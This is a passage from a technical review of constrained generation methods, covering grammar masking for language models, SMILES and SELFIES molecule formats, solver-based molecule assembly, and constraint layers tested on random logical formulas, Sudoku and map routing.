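On CommonGen, a test in which a model writes a sentence containing three to five given concepts, Ctrl-G and the beam search both met every requirement with the same GPT-2 model. The beam search took about half as long as Ctrl-G with 64 partial texts and about a fifth as long with four. It scored 47.9 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with sentences that people wrote, compared with 32.1 for Ctrl-G, but it was slightly worse on two other quality measures. Collura and colleagues took Ctrl-G's quality scores from its own paper, so differences in how the two groups computed BLEU may explain part of the gap.

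The beam search always returns the same text for a given input, so it suits tasks that need one good answer. Tasks that need varied outputs require a sampler such as Ctrl-G.

### Does an enforced format lower quality?

Researchers disagree about whether enforcement makes a model's answers worse. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) argues that masking imposes a "projection tax". At each step, masking makes the smallest change that removes the invalid tokens, with a KL divergence of $-\ln\alpha(h)$, and these divergences add up over the text. In the bracket example, the total is 2.3 for {} and 0.1 for []. The paper proposes letting the model write a draft without constraints, then produce the formatted answer with the draft in view. The draft also gives the model room to reason, which it lacks if the format starts with the final answer.

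*Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) attributes much of the harm from grammar constraints to the way tools apply them. A model may normally write a brace and a quotation mark as one token. If the tool allows only the brace, the model has to continue from a split that was rare in its training data. The paper found that such mismatches can significantly lower accuracy. Its method, DOMINO, avoids them by allowing tokens that span several grammatical units.

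Other results show that constraints can help. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) reports that a model with two billion parameters gained more from a constraint than one with 32 billion when the constraint closely matched the intended code. Zhang and colleagues tried Ctrl-G on 293 school mathematics problems in which TULU2 had failed to use every number in the question. Requiring the model to mention all the numbers produced about ten more correct answers, raising accuracy by 3.4 percentage points to 28.3%. This requirement could mislead a model when a question contains irrelevant numbers.

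Dang and colleagues' function-calling tests give an idea of how much accuracy ordinary masking loses. With 16 texts in parallel, masking chose the right function and arguments 69.7% of the time, compared with 71.6% for the HMM method. Distortion explains at most part of this gap, because about 5% of the masked outputs failed to meet the format. On database queries, the HMM method was two to three points better with four or eight parallel texts but almost four points worse with a single text, where sequential Monte Carlo cannot make corrections.

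The damage should therefore be small when the model already tends to write the required format and the format leaves room for reasoning. It is likely to be larger for an unfamiliar format. Training the model with the mask in place can also reduce the damage. *GrammarRL* (2026) does this with reinforcement learning, rewarding complete outputs generated under the grammar. The model can then learn to avoid early tokens that are valid but lead to poor completions.

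### Diffusion language models

A masked diffusion model fills in tokens in no fixed order, so a left-to-right parser cannot determine which tokens are allowed. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* credits Mündler and colleagues and Suresh and colleagues with extending grammar constraints to such models. The check has to determine whether a partly filled text can still become valid. For a context-free grammar and a fixed length, a standard parsing algorithm can do this by treating every hidden token as a wildcard.

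Checking each token against the grammar is not enough if the model fills in several tokens at once, because it chooses them independently, as in the XOR example. If two hidden tokens must become () or [], and the two possible brackets at each position are equally likely, half of the results are mismatched pairs such as (]. Masking doesn't prevent this because each bracket is part of a valid pair, so none are removed.

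Filling in one token at a time and checking again after each solves the problem but loses much of the speed of parallel generation. For rules that fit in an automaton, the backward calculation in Ctrl-G also solves it. The predictions within one step are independent, so the calculation needs no HMM and can draw a valid combination with exactly the right probability for that step. In the example, it would choose [] half the time and the other valid combination half the time. Over several steps, the distribution can still differ from the model's own distribution among valid texts, because each step ignores how likely the later steps are to produce valid text without the constraint.

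## Molecules with learned and built-in chemical rules

Chemists use generative models to propose new molecules, such as candidate drugs. Many of these models write each molecule as a string of text, and some strings break the rules of the notation or of chemistry. Grammar masking could prevent some of these errors, but chemists more often discard the faulty strings or use a format in which every string is valid. Surprisingly, models that can produce faulty strings often match real molecules better than models that use such a format.

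### Writing a molecule as a string

The standard format is SMILES, which David Weininger introduced in 1988. Letters stand for atoms, = and # stand for double and triple bonds, and parentheses enclose side branches. A pair of matching digits joins two atoms to close a ring. SMILES usually omits hydrogen atoms, because a program can add them wherever an atom can form more bonds.

For example, CC1CCC1 is a valid string for methylcyclobutane, a ring of four carbon atoms with a fifth attached. The two 1s join the second carbon to the last. Without the final 1, the string opens a ring that it never closes, so it does not describe a molecule.

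A well-formed string can also break the rules of chemistry. Lo, Pollice and colleagues (2023), in *Recent advances in the Self-Referencing Embedded Strings (SELFIES) library*, give the example CO=C. Its oxygen atom has a single bond to one carbon and a double bond to the other, three bonds in total, but a neutral oxygen atom normally forms only two. A model therefore has to match brackets and digits that may be far apart and count each atom's bonds.

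### How often trained models write valid SMILES

Every training molecule obeys these rules, and models learn them well from examples alone. The model in *Probabilistic generative transformer language models for generative design of molecules* took up to 100 passes through its data to exceed 80% validity. *Neural Proposals, Symbolic Guarantees* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists a validity rate of 95.9% for an LSTM, an older type of autoregressive network, on GuacaMol, a benchmark with about 1.27 million training molecules. *BioMatrix* (Pei, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model of the same name for molecules and proteins. Between 95.1% and 99.4% of the SMILES it wrote were valid.

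Validity can be much lower when the model has to predict a particular answer. *Transformer-based molecular fragment prediction using SMILES and DeepSMILES representations* reports that in a drug-design task, only 43.5% of the fragments predicted in SMILES were valid. DeepSMILES, a variant that avoids most unmatched brackets and ring digits, raised this to 54.2%. The valid predictions were about equally close to the correct fragments in both formats.

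### SELFIES

Krenn, Häse and colleagues (2019), in *Self-Referencing Embedded Strings (SELFIES)*, introduced a format in which every string decodes to a valid molecule. The decoder reads one symbol at a time and keeps track of how many more bonds the latest atom can form. If a symbol specifies too strong a bond, the decoder weakens it. The order of the new bond (1 for single, 2 for double, 3 for triple) is

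$$\min(i,\ \ell,\ d),$$

where $i$ is the number of bonds the previous atom has left, $\ell$ is the most the new atom can form, and $d$ is the order in the symbol. Lo and colleagues decode the string [=C][O][#C][F][C] as follows.

| Symbol | Bonds the previous atom has left | New bond | Molecule so far | Bonds the new atom has left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [=C] | – | none | C | 4 |
| [O] | 4 | single | CO | 1 |
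| [#C] | 1 | single | COC | 3 |
| [F] | 3 | single | COCF | 0 |
| [C] | 0 | none | COCF | – |

In the third step, the symbol specifies a carbon with a triple bond, but the oxygen has only one bond left. The bond order is therefore $\min(1,4,3)=1$, and the decoder makes a single bond. The decoder ignores the last symbol because fluorine can form only one bond.

Rings and branches need no matching symbols. After a ring symbol, the decoder reads the next symbol as a number and closes the ring that many atoms back. In [C][C][C][C][C][Ring1][Ring2], the final symbol stands for 3, so the last carbon bonds to the third carbon before it, forming methylcyclobutane. The decoder adds ring bonds at the end and leaves out any that would give an atom too many bonds.

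Krenn and colleagues tested both formats by changing random symbols in the string for the drug MDMA. After one change, 9.9% of the SMILES strings were valid, and after three changes, 1.1% were. All the SELFIES strings stayed valid. They also trained generative adversarial networks with 200 settings per format. In 10,000 samples, the best SELFIES network produced 7,889 different valid molecules, compared with 1,855 for the best SMILES network.

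The guarantee covers only the decoder's bond limits. The default limits exclude some real molecules, such as perchloric acid, whose chlorine atom forms seven bonds. They are also too loose for elements without their own limit, such as silicon, which the decoder allows to form eight bonds. Users can change these limits. Lo and colleagues also found that random SELFIES strings mostly gave small molecules, regardless of string length, because atoms such as fluorine end the chain early. Some valid molecules are therefore more likely than others even before training.

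### Invalid strings as a filter

Skinnider (2024), in *Invalid SMILES are beneficial rather than detrimental to chemical language models*, argued that preventing invalid strings makes the output worse. He trained the same kind of language model on the same molecules written in SMILES and in SELFIES, which prevents invalid strings. He then discarded the invalid SMILES and compared the remaining molecules with the training set. The SMILES models reproduced the training distribution better, although about a tenth of their strings were invalid. *ChemFixer* (2025) summarizes the finding as SELFIES models learning to produce a biased set of molecules and generalizing less well.

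Skinnider's explanation is that the model gives most invalid strings a low probability. Ludwig Cancer Research's *Ludwig Link* calls this "a self-corrective mechanism", because discarding the invalid strings also removes many of the model's poorer samples. A SELFIES model makes mistakes too, but the decoder turns them into valid molecules, so a validity check can't find them.

SMILES can write benzene, a ring of six carbon atoms, as c1ccccc1, where the lowercase letters mark an aromatic ring, a type of ring with unusually stable bonds. If a model leaves out one c, the result is c1cccc1. RDKit, the usual checking program, rejects this string because five such carbons cannot form an aromatic ring on their own, so a filter would remove it. In SELFIES, benzene is [C][=C][C][=C][C][=C][Ring1][=Branch1]. If a model leaves out the fifth symbol, the string decodes to C1=CC=C=C1, a five-membered ring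 under severe strain. A filter would keep this molecule because it obeys every bond limit.

The mutation test gives a rough idea of how much a filter for invalid strings could help. Suppose 10 of every 100 strings contain one random error. If 9.9% of the faulty SMILES are still valid, as in the MDMA test, filtering leaves about one faulty string among 91, whereas all 10 remain with SELFIES. The real benefit is probably smaller, because a trained model's mistakes are less obvious than random changes.

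Skinnider also tested whether invalid strings cause the improvement. He loosened the bond limits in SELFIES so that its models could produce impossible molecules, then discarded those. The remaining molecules matched the training set better than those from ordinary SELFIES models. This is stronger evidence than the comparison with SMILES, because SMILES and SELFIES differ in many other ways.

Separate research on chemical reactions also links invalid strings to low probability. *ConfRetro* compares five systems that predict which ingredients could make a given molecule. Of the predictions made by Graph2SMILES, 99.4% of the first choices were valid, but only 74.9% of the top ten were. The other four systems' lower-ranked predictions were also less often valid, but the drop was much smaller.

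### Later comparisons of the two formats

Most later comparisons also favour SMILES. *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025) trained models with between 500,000 and a billion parameters and found a lower loss per molecule with SMILES at every size. At 32 million parameters the difference was 2.8 bits, so the SELFIES model gave a typical molecule about a seventh of the probability that the SMILES model did. The SELFIES strings were also more than three times as long, with about 155 tokens per molecule compared with 47. Several SELFIES strings can decode to the same molecule (for example, [C][O][C][F] also gives COCF), but the loss counts only the string in the data, which may explain part of the difference in loss.

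Pei and colleagues compared the formats within BioMatrix. SELFIES raised validity to between 99.5% and 99.9%. It may have fallen short of 100% because a general language model can also write tokens that do not belong to SELFIES. But on a task involving functional groups (small groups of atoms with characteristic chemical behaviour), the success rate was 27.1% with SMILES and 0.5% with SELFIES. *How to Make Large Language Models Generate 100% Valid Molecules?* (2025) also found that large language models do worse with SELFIES.

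*PROFIS* reports that a system for designing molecules for a chosen drug target produced strained or unexpectedly large rings, long chains, and faulty versions of aromatic rings when it used SELFIES. The paper suggests that the large rings may occur because SELFIES uses the same symbols for atoms and numbers. For instance, [O] after a ring symbol stands for 10, so a model that writes it by mistake can create a ring of 11 atoms.

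SMILES models also have gaps in coverage. *Exploring the GDB-13 chemical space using deep generative models* found that these models had trouble producing molecules with many rings, especially complex ring systems, because their strings are long and have many digits to match. Filtering cannot fill these gaps because it only removes molecules.

Invalid strings can be corrected instead of discarded. *UnCorrupt SMILES* trained a transformer to do this after sorting the errors into six types, including unclosed rings and atoms with too many bonds. *ChemFixer* also corrects invalid molecules, to reach molecules that the generator would otherwise miss. If Skinnider is right, the corrected molecules will be less typical of the training data. That is a disadvantage for a model meant to match the data, but it could help in a search for unusual molecules.

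Krenn and colleagues' results are compatible with Skinnider's because Krenn's group counted distinct valid molecules, while Skinnider measured how closely the output matched the training set. The SMILES network in Krenn's study also produced so few usable molecules that filtering would have left little. SELFIES still suits methods that change strings at random, such as genetic algorithms, because almost every random change to a SMILES string makes it invalid. Filtering adds little computation for a well-trained language model, which at 95.9% validity needs an average of only 1.04 attempts per valid molecule.

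### Assembling molecules with a solver

Geng and colleagues' method, Neuro-Symbolic Graph Generative Modeling (NSGGM), assembles molecules from fragments instead of writing them as strings. A network proposes a list of fragments, and a solver joins them. The fragments are rings and small non-ring pieces cut from the training molecules, each with marked atoms where it can join others.

The solver joins two fragments by merging an atom of one with an atom of the same element in the other. For example, it can build toluene by merging one carbon of a benzene ring with one end of a two-carbon fragment. It must keep each fragment intact, connect them all, and respect the bond limits. If $b(w)$ is the number of bonds that atom $w$ has within its own fragment, a group of merged atoms must satisfy

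$$\sum_{w} b(w)-\Delta\le \text{maximum bonds for the element},$$

where $\Delta$ corrects for bonds that two fused rings share. In toluene, the merged carbon has three bonds from the ring and one from the other fragment, which is exactly carbon's limit of four. Merging a second two-carbon fragment at the same atom would make five, so the solver would reject it.

The network also predicts which earlier fragment each new one should attach to, and whether they should share an atom or a bond. The solver treats these predictions as preferences and follows them where the hard rules allow. The predictions have a large effect on quality. When Geng and colleagues removed the predictions about where to attach and let the solver leave fragments unconnected, 62.5% of the generated molecules were in separate pieces.

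The table compares NSGGM with other generators on GuacaMol, with no rules beyond ordinary chemistry. The last column shows how closely the output matches the reference molecules. The score is the Fréchet ChemNet distance, a counterpart of FID for molecules, rescaled so that 100 is a perfect match.

| Method | Valid | New | Match to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM writing SMILES | 95.9% | 91.2% | 91.3 |
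| NSGGM | 100% | 98.9% | 86.1 |
| MiCaM | 100% | 98.6% | 73.1 |
| DiGress | 85.2% | 99.9% | 68.0 |
| MoLeR | 100% | 99.1% | 62.5 |

The LSTM matched the data better than every method that produced only valid molecules, which fits Skinnider's argument. Part of its lead may come from copying, since almost 9% of its molecules were in the training set. DiGress, a diffusion model, had the lowest validity and also matched the data poorly, so being able to generate invalid molecules is not enough for a good match.

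NSGGM's guarantee also comes with reduced coverage. Its vocabulary keeps every type of ring from the training set but only the most common non-ring fragments, so it cannot build some of the molecules it trained on.

### Rules stated at the time of use

The main advantage of a solver is that a user can add a new rule without retraining the network. To test this, Geng and colleagues created MolSAT, a benchmark of logical requirements modelled on those in drug discovery. It has four families of tasks:

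- **Filter cascade:** The molecule must contain certain structures and avoid others. One task requires a pyridine ring and a nitrile group but forbids nitro and sulfonamide groups.
- **Disjunctive selection:** Any of several groups will do. One task requires a thiazole ring, at least one of three groups, and no nitro group.
- **Hybrid compound:** The task combines choices with conditions, such as "if there is a pyrimidine ring, there must be a trifluoromethyl group".
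- **Coupled choices:** One choice determines another. A molecule must contain either pyridine or pyrimidine but not both, and either a nitrile or a sulfonamide but not both, with the nitrile going with pyridine.

Each family has tasks at three levels. At least 0.5% of the training molecules satisfy the high-support tasks, fewer satisfy the low-support tasks, and none satisfy the zero-support tasks. The table gives the share of NSGGM's attempts that succeeded.

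| Family | High support | Low support | Zero support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter cascade | 98.9% | 99.9% | 79.7% |
| Disjunctive selection | 100.0% | 99.9% | 84.1% |
| Hybrid compound | 96.7% | 99.7% and 96.0% | 63.9% |
| Coupled choices | 99.6% | 98.9% | 85.6% |

For comparison, the researchers generated molecules with two purely neural systems, MoLeR and GenMol, and discarded those that broke the rule. On the high-support disjunctive task, MoLeR succeeded 23% of the time and GenMol 51%. On the zero-support tasks, neither produced a correct molecule in a million attempts per task.

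The experiment doesn't show that neural generators are unable to represent strict logical rules and extend them to new cases, although Geng and colleagues take this collapse as evidence that they are. The two systems never received the rules. They started from training molecules that satisfied the rule, and no such molecules exist for the zero-support tasks. Even a perfect model of the training data would fail this test, as it would with the withheld rules in the Raven's matrices.

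Every training example satisfies the bond limit, so a network can learn it from the data. A chemist's request for a new combination of structures is not in the data, and a model can follow it only if the request is part of its input. NSGGM passes the request to the solver. A language model could receive it in a prompt, as the OpenAI models did when writing sentences with required words. Comparing NSGGM with such a model would better test whether learned systems can follow new rules.

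Filtering also takes more attempts when fewer molecules in the training data satisfy the rule. A model that matched the training set exactly would need an average of about 100 attempts per success for the first filter task and 3,300 for the rarest low-support task. For a zero-support task, filtering may never succeed. Skinnider's case for filtering therefore applies to rules that most of the model's outputs already satisfy.

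Where filtering works, it can be much faster. On the high- and low-support tasks, GenMol took less than 0.1 seconds per correct molecule, while NSGGM took between 0.5 and 4.9 seconds. This is partly because GenMol ran in parallel on a graphics processor, while NSGGM built its molecules one at a time. On the zero-support tasks, NSGGM took between 4.6 and 8.9 seconds.

### What the solver guarantees

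When the solver succeeds, it returns the list of merged atoms, which a user can check against the formula. When it proves that no solution exists, it identifies the rules that conflict. That proof covers only the fragments the network proposed, so a different set might still work. Geng and colleagues stopped the solver after 30 seconds and counted both timeouts and proofs of no solution as failures, which accounts for much of the lower success on zero-support tasks.

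The guarantee against forbidden structures is limited because the formula refers to particular fragments in the proposed list. The solver can rule out a nitro group made from those fragments while another nitro group occurs elsewhere in the molecule. Rings can cause the same problem, since a quinoline ring system contains a pyridine ring. This may explain why, on one low-support hybrid task, the solver found a solution every time but only 96.0% of the attempts passed the benchmark's check of the whole molecule. The two figures come from separate runs, so chance may account for part of the difference.

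A molecule that passes may still be of no use to a chemist. The built-in rules check for about the same things as RDKit's standard checks and leave out the molecule's three-dimensional shape. MolSAT does not measure whether a molecule is stable or possible to make. Geng and colleagues note that medicinal chemists' knowledge is often too loosely defined to write down as strict logic.

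## Random formulas that compare learning with solvers and constraint layers

In the molecule experiments, the solver received each new rule but the neural generators did not, so the results could not show which approach handles a rule better. Buleshnyi and colleagues made a fairer comparison. They generated a random logical rule together with training examples that all obey it, so a network can learn the rule from the examples while a solver or a constraint layer applies the written version to the same task. On yes-or-no outputs, the most accurate system was a network that never received the written rule. Experiments on Sudoku and map routes show that newer layers that guarantee valid output can still often give wrong answers.

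### Generating a rule and matching data

Each rule is a formula that consists of clauses. A clause joins a few yes-or-no variables with OR, and all the clauses must hold at once. The paper gives an example with three outputs. If $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ stand for them, and ¬ means "not", the formula is

$$(\lnot a_1\lor a_2\lor a_3)\land(a_1\lor\lnot a_2\lor a_3).$$

The first clause fails only for the output 100 and the second only for 010, so the other six outputs are valid.

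In the main experiments, each task has 10 numbers as input and 15 yes-or-no outputs. To make the data, a neural network turns random inputs into candidate outputs. When a candidate breaks the formula, a solver replaces it with the valid output that differs from it in the fewest bits. Each input has a single correct output, so this is a prediction task, and novelty and coverage don't apply. Buleshnyi and colleagues measured accuracy (the share of predictions with every bit correct) and the share of predictions that violate the formula.

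The difficulty of the task depends on how invalid candidates are handled. When the researchers discarded invalid candidates and drew new inputs, a plain network predicted 90.7% of the outputs correctly. When they repaired the candidates instead, the network predicted 70.8% correctly, because the repaired data contained a wider variety of outputs. The comparisons below use repaired data.

### Why difficulty peaks at a ratio of 2

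The main setting for a formula is its ratio of clauses to variables. The small formula above has a ratio of 2/3. With 15 variables, there are 32,768 possible outputs, and a ratio of 2 means 30 clauses. Each clause involves three variables and forbids one of their eight combinations of values, so it rules out an eighth of the possible outputs, though clauses often rule out the same ones. The program that generates the formula picks one output in advance and keeps only clauses which that output satisfies, so every formula has at least one valid output. These 15-variable formulas have an average of about 700 valid outputs at a ratio of 2 and about 30 at a ratio of 4.

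The plain network was least accurate at a ratio of about 2. At lower ratios, the formula changes few of the candidate outputs, so it adds little to what the network has to learn. At higher ratios, there are few possible outputs. A sample of 3,000 examples contained about 75 different outputs at a ratio of 2 and only about 15 at a ratio of 4.

### Four ways to predict the output

The plain network gives each bit its own probability and rounds it to 0 or 1. The result can be invalid even when each bit takes its more likely value. Suppose an input leaves the network uncertain between three valid outputs of the small formula: 110 with probability 45%, 000 with 35% and 101 with 20%. The first bit is then 1 with probability 65%, the second with 45% and the third with 20%, so rounding gives 100, which is invalid.

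Solver repair changes the finished prediction to the nearest valid output, ignoring the network's probabilities. For example, the prediction 100 is invalid, but flipping any one bit makes it valid, giving 000, 110 or 101. All three are equally near, so the solver may return any of them, even though 110 is more than twice as likely to be correct as 101.

According to *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks* (2025), CCN+ (short for coherent-by-construction network) builds the rule into the network by adding a layer on top that enforces the requirements, and it adapts the training loss to that layer. The layer corrects the variables in a set order and turns each clause into a rule about the last variable in it. If the order is first, second, third, the clause that forbids 100 becomes "if the first bit is 1 and the second is 0, the third must be 1". The layer then changes 100 to 101, the least likely of the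 three.

The fourth system, a sequential model, never receives the formula. It adds a second network that sets the bits one at a time, using the plain network's probabilities and the bits it has already set. In the example, it would set the first bit to 1. Given that, the second bit is 1 with probability 45/65, or 69%, so it would set the second bit to 1 and then the third to 0, which gives 110. It also uses beam search, keeping three partial outputs at a time. The model can still produce invalid outputs, because nothing enforces the rule.

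### Accuracy and violations

The table shows the accuracy gain over the plain network, in percentage points, and the violation rates of the two systems that can break the rule.

| Ratio | Solver repair | CCN+ | Sequential model | Violations, plain network | Violations, sequential model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +3.86 | +1.02 | +7.48 | 10.46% | 1.12% |
| 3 | +2.90 | +0.02 | +6.16 | 8.68% | 0.44% |
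| 4 | +1.60 | −1.58 | +3.14 | 4.04% | 0.00% |

Solver repair can only help when the prediction is invalid, so its gain can't exceed the plain network's violation rate. At a ratio of 2, 10.46% of the plain network's predictions were invalid and repair gained 3.86 points, so it found the correct output for roughly 37% of the invalid predictions. The sequential model could gain more because it can also avoid outputs that are valid but wrong.

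The data probably favoured solver repair, because the researchers had used the same repair procedure to make the correct outputs. A network that reproduced the original candidates exactly would get every answer right after repair. This makes the sequential model's lead more convincing.

It is less clear that the sequential model learned the formula. At a ratio of 2, the data contained only about a tenth of the valid outputs, and the test examples came from the same source as the training examples. A model that had learned which outputs tend to occur would rarely break the rule, even if it could not recognize the other valid outputs. Withholding some valid outputs from training would help to distinguish such a model from one that had learned the rule, as it would in the parity experiments.

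Buleshnyi and colleagues suggest adding solver repair to the sequential model. At a ratio of 2, this could raise accuracy by at most 1.12 points, but it would guarantee valid output.

### How training-set size changes the value of a rule

To find out when a written rule is most useful, the researchers kept the ratio at 2 and varied the number of training examples. The table again gives gains over a plain network trained on the same examples.

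| Training examples | Solver repair | CCN+ | Sequential model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | +5.29 | +0.82 | +8.36 |
| 400 | +6.14 | +0.02 | +9.40 |
| 4,000 | +2.91 | −0.59 | +6.14 |
| 8,000 | +2.40 | −0.89 | +4.82 |
| 16,000 | +1.70 | −1.31 | +3.91 |

Solver repair helped more than three times as much with 80 examples as with 16,000, probably because a network trained on more data breaks the rule less often. The sequential model's advantage over the plain network also shrank with more data. Its gain with 80 examples has a standard error of 3.4 points, so its lead over solver repair could be due to chance.

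CCN+ made the predictions slightly worse with thousands of examples. Buleshnyi and colleagues suggest that it may suffer from shortcuts because it corrects outputs heuristically. The three-bit example shows how a fixed order can lead to a poor correction, although CCN+ trains with its layer in place and could learn to avoid some poor corrections.

### Outputs that are real numbers

For real-valued outputs, the researchers replaced the yes-or-no variables in a formula with conditions such as "this output lies between 0.2 and 0.6". These tasks never become trivial at high ratios, because infinitely many valid outputs remain.

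Solver repair lowered the average error by 2.6% at a ratio of 1 and by 5.0% at a ratio of 4. Stoian and Giunchiglia's layer, which had removed all violations from generated tables, raised the error by 38% at a ratio of 2. The layer adjusts one output at a time, so an early change may force larger changes later. Above a ratio of 2, the layer took too long to prepare.

Even moving a prediction to the nearest valid value can increase its error. If an output must be either at most 0.3 or at least 0.7, the solver moves a prediction of 0.45 to 0.3, which is farther from the correct value if that value is 0.7. The sequential model does not yet handle real numbers, so the comparison does not show whether learning would also have done better on real-valued outputs.

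### When only the result of the formula is known

In a separate set of tests, the training labels indicated only whether the hidden outputs satisfied the formula. DeepProbLog, which computes the probability of a label from a network's predictions and a logic program, received the formula, while a plain network predicted the label directly.

DeepProbLog did better than the plain network at intermediate ratios, and the two performed similarly when the formula was very loose or very strict. DeepProbLog's advantage was largest with small networks and disappeared as the networks became deeper. When the researchers made the hidden outputs a more complex function of the input, the plain network got worse, but DeepProbLog hardly changed. A written rule can thus make up for limited network capacity as well as limited data. These tests scored only the label, so they would not have revealed a reasoning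 shortcut.

Buleshnyi and colleagues did not test logic penalties such as the semantic loss, and DeepProbLog was the only system they tested with indirect labels. They compared the four prediction methods only on rules about the outputs alone. The plain network violated rules that link inputs and outputs much more often, so the methods could rank differently on them. The results are a reason to include a sequential model in future comparisons, but they don't show that enforcement is unnecessary.

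### Renormalizing over the valid outputs

A layer can guarantee validity without losing the network's probabilities. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, set the probability of every invalid output to zero and rescale the rest:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{q(y\mid x)\,c(x,y)}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}q(y\mid x)\,c(x,y),$$

where $q$ is the network's distribution over outputs and $c$ is 1 for a valid output and 0 for an invalid one.

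In the three-bit example, the plain network's separate predictions give 100 a probability of $0.65\cdot0.55\cdot0.80=0.286$ and 010 a probability of 0.126. Both are invalid, so the valid outputs have a total probability of $Z=1-0.286-0.126=0.588$. Dividing by $Z$ raises the probability of 110 from 0.234 to about 40%. The output 000 gets 26% and 101 gets 12%. The layer therefore chooses 110, whereas solver repair treats all three as equal and CCN+ chooses 101.

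When the bits are independent, $Z$ is also the probability that the semantic loss is designed to raise. The layer divides by $Z$ instead of penalizing a low $Z$, so no probability is left on invalid outputs. The layer also allows $q$ to include dependencies between bits, for example by mixing several independent predictors. A mix of three predictors, each certain of one output, could reproduce the original probabilities of 45%, 35% and 20% exactly.

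As with the semantic loss, using a circuit avoids listing all the outputs. If one circuit represents $q$ and a compatible one represents $c$, the time to compute $Z$ grows with the product of their sizes. The computation is fast only when the rule has a reasonably small circuit.

Ahmed and colleagues tested the layer on the 4×4 grids used for the semantic loss, and it predicted 37.6% of the shortest paths correctly, compared with 28.5% for the semantic loss. On 12×12 maps from the video game Warcraft II, the network had to find the route with the lowest total weight between two corners from a picture of the terrain.

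| Method | Routes identical to the correct one | Valid routes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 55.0% | 56.9% |
| Semantic loss | 59.4% | 61.2% |
| Semantic Probabilistic Layer | 78.2% | 100% |

Validity alone does not explain such gains. Ahmed and colleagues compared their layer with an earlier one that also guaranteed valid outputs, using 12 datasets with hierarchical labels, where, for example, anything labeled a cat must also be labeled an animal. Their layer got the full set of labels right significantly more often on 11 datasets and about equally often on the other. A layer that can represent dependencies between labels may choose better among the valid outputs.

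### Fixing variables in order

The circuit for a complex rule can become too large to use. To avoid computing a probability for all the valid outputs together, the layer in *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) fixes the variables in order and limits each to the values that the earlier choices allow. Each variable can have several possible values, such as the nine digits in a Sudoku cell.

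Fixing variables in order can lead to a dead end. For example, suppose three cells must contain different digits from 1 to 3, and the third cell can only be 1 or 2. If the first two cells contain 1 and 2, no digit is left for the third. Before any predictions, CASPER works backward from the last variable and adds rules that prevent such cases, which lets the layer guarantee a valid output. Here it adds the rule that one of the first two cells must contain 3. If the first cell contains 1, the layer allows only 3 in the second, so the third can be 2.

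When the network's top value for a variable is not allowed, CASPER changes its probabilities by projection. Let $y_j$ be the original probabilities, $t$ an allowed value, $\varepsilon$ a small margin, and $A$ the set of other values whose probability is at least $y_t-\varepsilon$. The new probabilities are

$$z_t=\frac{y_t+\sum_{j\in A}y_j+|A|\,\varepsilon}{1+|A|},\qquad z_j=z_t-\varepsilon\ \text{ for } j\in A,$$

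and all the others stay the same. If several values are allowed, the layer chooses the one that requires the smallest change.

In the paper's example, a shape must be yellow, but the network gives yellow a probability of 0.3 and the other two colours 0.5 and 0.2. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, only the colour at 0.5 is in $A$. Yellow becomes $(0.3+0.5+0.01)/2=0.405$, the colour at 0.5 becomes 0.395, and the third colour stays at 0.2. The total is still 1, and yellow now has the highest probability. This formula may change more values than an exact projection would, but it needs no sorting and runs quickly on a graphics processor.

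Konathala and colleagues prove that the smallest change always selects the allowed value with the highest original probability. CASPER therefore makes the same decisions as it would by masking the forbidden values and choosing the most probable remaining one. The projection matters mainly during training, because it lets the gradient pass through the layer.

Choosing the best value at each step does not always give the best complete output. In the three-bit example, CASPER would set the first bit to 1 and the second to 0, which leaves only 1 for the third. It would return 101, as CCN+ does, even though 110 is more likely.

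In a test on sums of handwritten digits, a network read 16 digits and separately predicted their total. The total was right 4.3% of the time without the CASPER layer and 84.0% of the time with it applied at prediction time. The network read 98.9% of the digits correctly, so a program that added up its readings would also get about $0.989^{16}$, or 84%, of the totals right. The layer's written rule supplied the addition, and the network's reading accuracy hardly changed.

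### Sudoku with handwritten clues

Each puzzle in the Sudoku test starts with an average of 36 handwritten digits. One network reads them and a second fills in the board. A third network blanks out cells it classifies as unreliable, and a Prolog program solves the remaining puzzle. Konathala and colleagues placed CASPER after the second network and compared it with A-NeSI and CTSketch, two methods that approximate the rule during training.

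| Method | Boards correct before Prolog | Reading errors recovered | Boards correct after Prolog |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-NeSI | 18.9% | 89.5% | 70.0% |
| CTSketch | 25.2% | 88.2% | 81.0% |
| CASPER | 66.0% | 94.2% | 84.7% |

The 66% figure is for boards that a constraint layer has corrected, while the 25% figure is for uncorrected boards. After the Prolog program, which encodes the Sudoku rules, is applied, CASPER's lead over CTSketch is only 3.7 points. The results were similar when a language model, Qwen2.5-14B, filled in the boards: 65.3% against 25.4% before Prolog, and 81.8% against 80.0% after it.

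The methods also differed in training. For CASPER, the researchers kept the pretrained reading and board-filling networks fixed and trained only the network that blanks out cells. For CTSketch, they trained all three further. They don't report how many boards the original networks got right without a layer, so it is hard to separate the layer's effect from that of the extra training.

CASPER applies the rule to each row, column and box separately, because enforcing all the Sudoku rules together would require too much computation in the preparation step. The proof of validity covers each of these 27 groups individually but not the whole board, since a correction in a row could create a repeat in a column. Purely learned recursive networks score above 99% on difficult Sudokus, although they receive the clues as numbers, so they don't have to read handwriting.

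### Valid routes that are not the cheapest

Konathala and colleagues also used the Warcraft maps at two sizes. All the methods in the table use the same type of image network. A route is valid if it is connected and leads from one corner to the other.

| Method | 12×12: valid | 12×12: cheapest | 30×30: valid | 30×30: cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 62.5% | 59.7% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
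| CTSketch | 62.8% | 60.4% | 6.1% | 5.1% |
| CCN+ | 100% | 74.2% | timed out | timed out |
| CASPER in training only | 60.5% | 57.8% | 9.4% | 5.7% |
| CASPER at prediction only | 100% | 78.3% | 100% | 11.5% |
| CASPER in both | 100% | 78.7% | 100% | 12.1% |

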